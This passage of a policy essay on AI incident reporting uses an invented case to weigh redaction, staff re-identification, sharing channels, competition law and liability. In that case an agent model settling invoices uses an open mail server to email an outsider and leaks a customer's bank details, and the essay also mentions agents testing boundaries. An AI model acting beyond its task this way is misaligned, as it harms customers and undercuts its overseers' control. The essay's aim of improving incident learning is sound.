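| Timeline | Alert 2 March, 16:40; email 3 March, 14:07; discovery 4 March, 09:15 | Alert 21 hours before the email; discovery 19 hours after it | March; discovery within a day |
| Model | Internal name, training stage and reward design | Unreleased model, trained to persist at long tasks | Unreleased model |
| Instructions | Full prompt | Full prompt without internal tool names | Settle the invoices; no ban on contacting outsiders |
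| Way out | Server address and login | Type of server and the settings to check | A mail server that staff had left open |
| Earlier warning | Names and full statements of the engineer and her colleague | Staff saw an alert but believed a colleague had closed the server | Same as for developers |
| Management decision | Head of testing postponed the mail block to protect a launch date | A manager postponed the mail block for a week because of schedule pressure | Same as for developers |
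| People affected | Names of the company, clerk and customer, with the emails | One company; one customer's bank details | Same as for developers |
| Corrective steps | Named owner and date for each | Responsible team and date for each | What the company has done and what remains |

Before sharing the record with other developers, the developer removes names, the login, the reward design and the launch date. It keeps the server settings, so that others can check their own systems, and the intervals between events, so that they can judge how quickly their staff would have to react. The public doesn't need the server settings, and attackers might use them. The company that received the email needs more detail than either group, and the agencies recommend giving an affected organisation's responders the timeline and transcripts.

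The postponed mail block appears in all three versions. If the company deleted that row, readers would see a careless engineer and a colleague who misinformed her but would not learn that management had put off a control that could have stopped the email. OpenAI's August report left a similar impression of the staff on call.

Removing the engineer's name may not hide her, either. She is far easier to identify than a pilot who reports to NASA. Suppose six developers share records and each has 30 people on its safety team, for 180 candidates. If only two of the companies test models on office work, 60 remain. Ten of those 60 take turns on call, and two were on duty that week, one at each company. Anyone who can work out which company it was, perhaps because the clerk has talked to a reporter, can then identify her.

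A company can make it harder to identify the people involved by publishing several incidents together each quarter, giving the month instead of the date, and writing "staff" instead of "the engineer on call". But another developer whose agents sent strange emails in March might need the exact date to see whether the cases were connected. Even with these changes, the engineer's managers would know who she was.

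### Where records can go now

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) takes its title from the number of reports in the database as of 14 May. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each submission. Many reports are news articles, and several may cover the same event, so the database contains fewer incidents than reports.

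The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to compile reports, largely from the news. It was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that rate it would collect 6,173 reports in about 19 months, a total that took the AI Incident Database eight years. The difference reflects how the two collect reports, not how dangerous AI has become. McGregor recommends comparing harm with use. Self-driving cars, for example, can become safer per mile while more of them take to the road. Developers could help by publishing the number of test runs alongside the number of incidents.

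The OECD also has a common reporting framework, which lists 29 pieces of information that an AI incident report might contain. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning it into an international standard. Garris reports in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the working draft had 36 items by May and a target completion date of October 2027. The draft's definition of an incident includes near misses. But the standard won't specify who must report, when or to whom, or who should run the reporting system. Its largest group of items describes harm, which makes it better suited to reporting a past accident than to warning others about an open mail server.

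Developers can also share information privately. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed an agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

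The invented email doesn't fit this agreement well. Members could perhaps share it under model autonomy, one of the examples of a worrying capability, but the postponed mail block is a management failure, not a property of the model. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in a discussion of *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check how the Forum would handle such a case. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements among its members, but gives no figures. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers too.

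The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own, because a broad legal duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. GovAI wants governments to require near-miss reports. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so the Forum's position suits them. Warning others about OpenAI's message board would have been an obvious use of the agreement, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so.

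Banks, electricity companies and other industries have long run information sharing and analysis centres, whose members warn each other about cyberattacks. They mark messages under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation and to its clients if they need it to protect themselves, though a stricter amber marking excludes clients. Green information may circulate within the wider security community, and clear information may go to anyone. The version of the email record for other developers might be marked amber and the public version clear. However, the markings are a convention that relies on trust, and a court can ignore them.

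The US cybersecurity agency also has a playbook for partners to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, which includes a checklist (CISA, 2025). President Trump's 2025 AI plan called for a centre for sharing information about AI. In August 2026, members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed another scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which is still a draft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, it would accept confidential reports of near misses as well as incidents, and no single company could control its findings. The magazine quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who thinks near misses would be the most valuable part because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

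NIST plans to look at what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should exchange them. It may update its guides on logging and on sharing threat information, and it will set up a group where companies, researchers and officials can share lessons. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists proposed a firmer system, in which an international body would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. By 24 October, nearly 500 people had signed the proposal, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) adds that developers would have to report every security incident connected with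 a containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public.

| Channel | Who contributes | Who can read | Who checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Everyone | Human reviewers | Events that companies keep private |
| OECD monitor | Software, largely from the news | Everyone | Mostly software | Events the press hasn't covered |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Those companies | No published procedure | Outside scrutiny; failures of management |
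| Cybersecurity sharing centres | Member organisations | Depends on the marking | Varies | Incidents caused by an AI system instead of an attacker |
| Proposed registry | Developers and testers of models that can carry out cyberattacks | The new body, and later everyone | Not settled | Near misses; government backing |

The registry would fill the biggest gap, because developers would have to report incidents that nobody else had noticed. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, did not sign the letter and argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, a registry would be even more useful, because engineers can avoid failures they have read about. The lack of political support is a bigger obstacle. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

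### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law limits what companies can put in a shared record. Rivals may not use safety meetings to coordinate prices or product launches, which is another reason to remove the launch date from the developers' version. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be illegal. Their statement covered technical details of attacks and did not address AI developers comparing how they train and test their models.

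In April 2026, people familiar with the matter said that uncertainty about competition law was already limiting what the Forum's members told each other about Chinese companies copying their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Copying threatens the companies' profits as well as safety, so sharing information about it is harder to justify under competition law than sharing a report of an agent that emailed a stranger. A cautious lawyer may still advise against sharing either. In June, the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on competition and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to government agencies (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

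The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses some of these questions for cyberattacks. It protects companies from lawsuits and competition claims when they share *cyber threat indicators*, which include technical details of security weaknesses. Indicators they give the federal government are also exempt from public records requests. Before sharing indicators, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

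Congress let the Act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. A company that wants to share information should check whether Congress has renewed the protection since then. Even when in force, the Act would cover only part of the invented record. The settings of the open mail server would probably qualify as an indicator, but the engineer's belief that a colleague had closed it and the manager's decision would not.

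### Candour and liability

McGregor observes that companies cooperate on security more readily than on accidents, because the data that would make a product safer can also show that it was defective. In the invented case, other developers would learn most from knowing that a manager postponed the mail block because of schedule pressure. A lawyer for the customer whose bank details leaked would want the same fact as evidence that the company knowingly accepted a risk. Hoefer argues that good records also help evaluators decide what to test and insurers judge which precautions work. A company that writes vaguely to protect itself therefore leaves developers, evaluators and insurers less informed.

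A company can have a lawyer oversee an investigation so that *legal privilege* protects the report, but this is a poor basis for sharing, because a company that gives a privileged report to a competitor will usually lose the protection. It may lose the protection even if it doesn't share the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The bank's lawyers had overseen the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one even without the lawsuits. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a customer's lawyer could still ask an engineer under oath what she saw.

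A company could instead delay releasing its incident records. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, which would be enough time to fix many mail servers. But people can usually sue for years after an incident. By the time the risk of a lawsuit had passed, developers would have replaced the model several times and the lesson would be out of date.

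A trusted intermediary could collect full records from several companies, combine similar cases and publish the patterns it finds. Combining cases would also make it harder to identify the engineers involved. The intermediary must be independent enough for the public to believe it, which is difficult for the Forum because its members support it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board to investigate cybersecurity and AI incidents, with no regulatory role. Unless the law protects an intermediary's files, a plaintiff could ask a court to order it to hand them over.

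The other approach is to publish the facts and protect what staff say about them, much as American hospitals can protect safety analyses but not the patient's medical record. The company would publish logs, instructions, controls and the dates of decisions, but keep the engineer's statement and her opinion of her manager confidential. But the logs don't show why she ignored the alert, so the company can explain this only by drawing on her statement.

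Having the company publish its explanation of an incident is still the most promising approach, if a law prevents that explanation from being used as evidence against the company. American law already excludes the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil suits. A customer suing the company could still prove the case with logs and witnesses. Under a narrower existing rule, federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent, so the company takes less risk by listing its corrective steps than by explaining why it needed them.

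### The case for publishing everything

Some people would object to this filtering because companies choose what to remove and have an incentive to remove what embarrasses them. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by the organisations involved. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, and that some of the organisations whose systems the models entered never noticed. A private exchange among six large developers doesn't help those organisations, or a university that trains its own agents.

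Experience in cybersecurity supports this view. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and four allied authorities advised software makers to avoid blanket confidentiality agreements and undisclosed fixes. Six days earlier, CISA had published an account of its own failure, as Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes. Someone had left keys to its internal cloud systems in a public code repository. The researcher who found them sent nine emails that nobody answered, and the agency learned of the problem from a reporter. It admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined and that it had to write a plan for such incidents while handling this one. The researcher praised the agency for publishing what most organisations would hide, though it may have found candour easier because a reporter already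 knew.

Supporters of full publication are right that anyone who wants to withhold something should have to justify it. But publishing everything would expose the customer's bank details and give attackers a working login. It would probably also lead the next engineer who ignores an alert to give a much shorter statement. The scientists' letter calls for transparency for both learning and accountability, and these two aims conflict most over an engineer's statement.

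A developer could publish incident records by default and explain, by category, what it has left out and why. An outside evaluator could read the full file and confirm that the omissions don't change the account of what happened, as METR may do at Anthropic. In the invented case, the company would permanently withhold the names, the bank details and the reward design, and would release the server settings once other users had secured theirs. It would immediately disclose that it had postponed the mail block, although few companies' lawyers would agree to that while a plaintiff could still use it in court.
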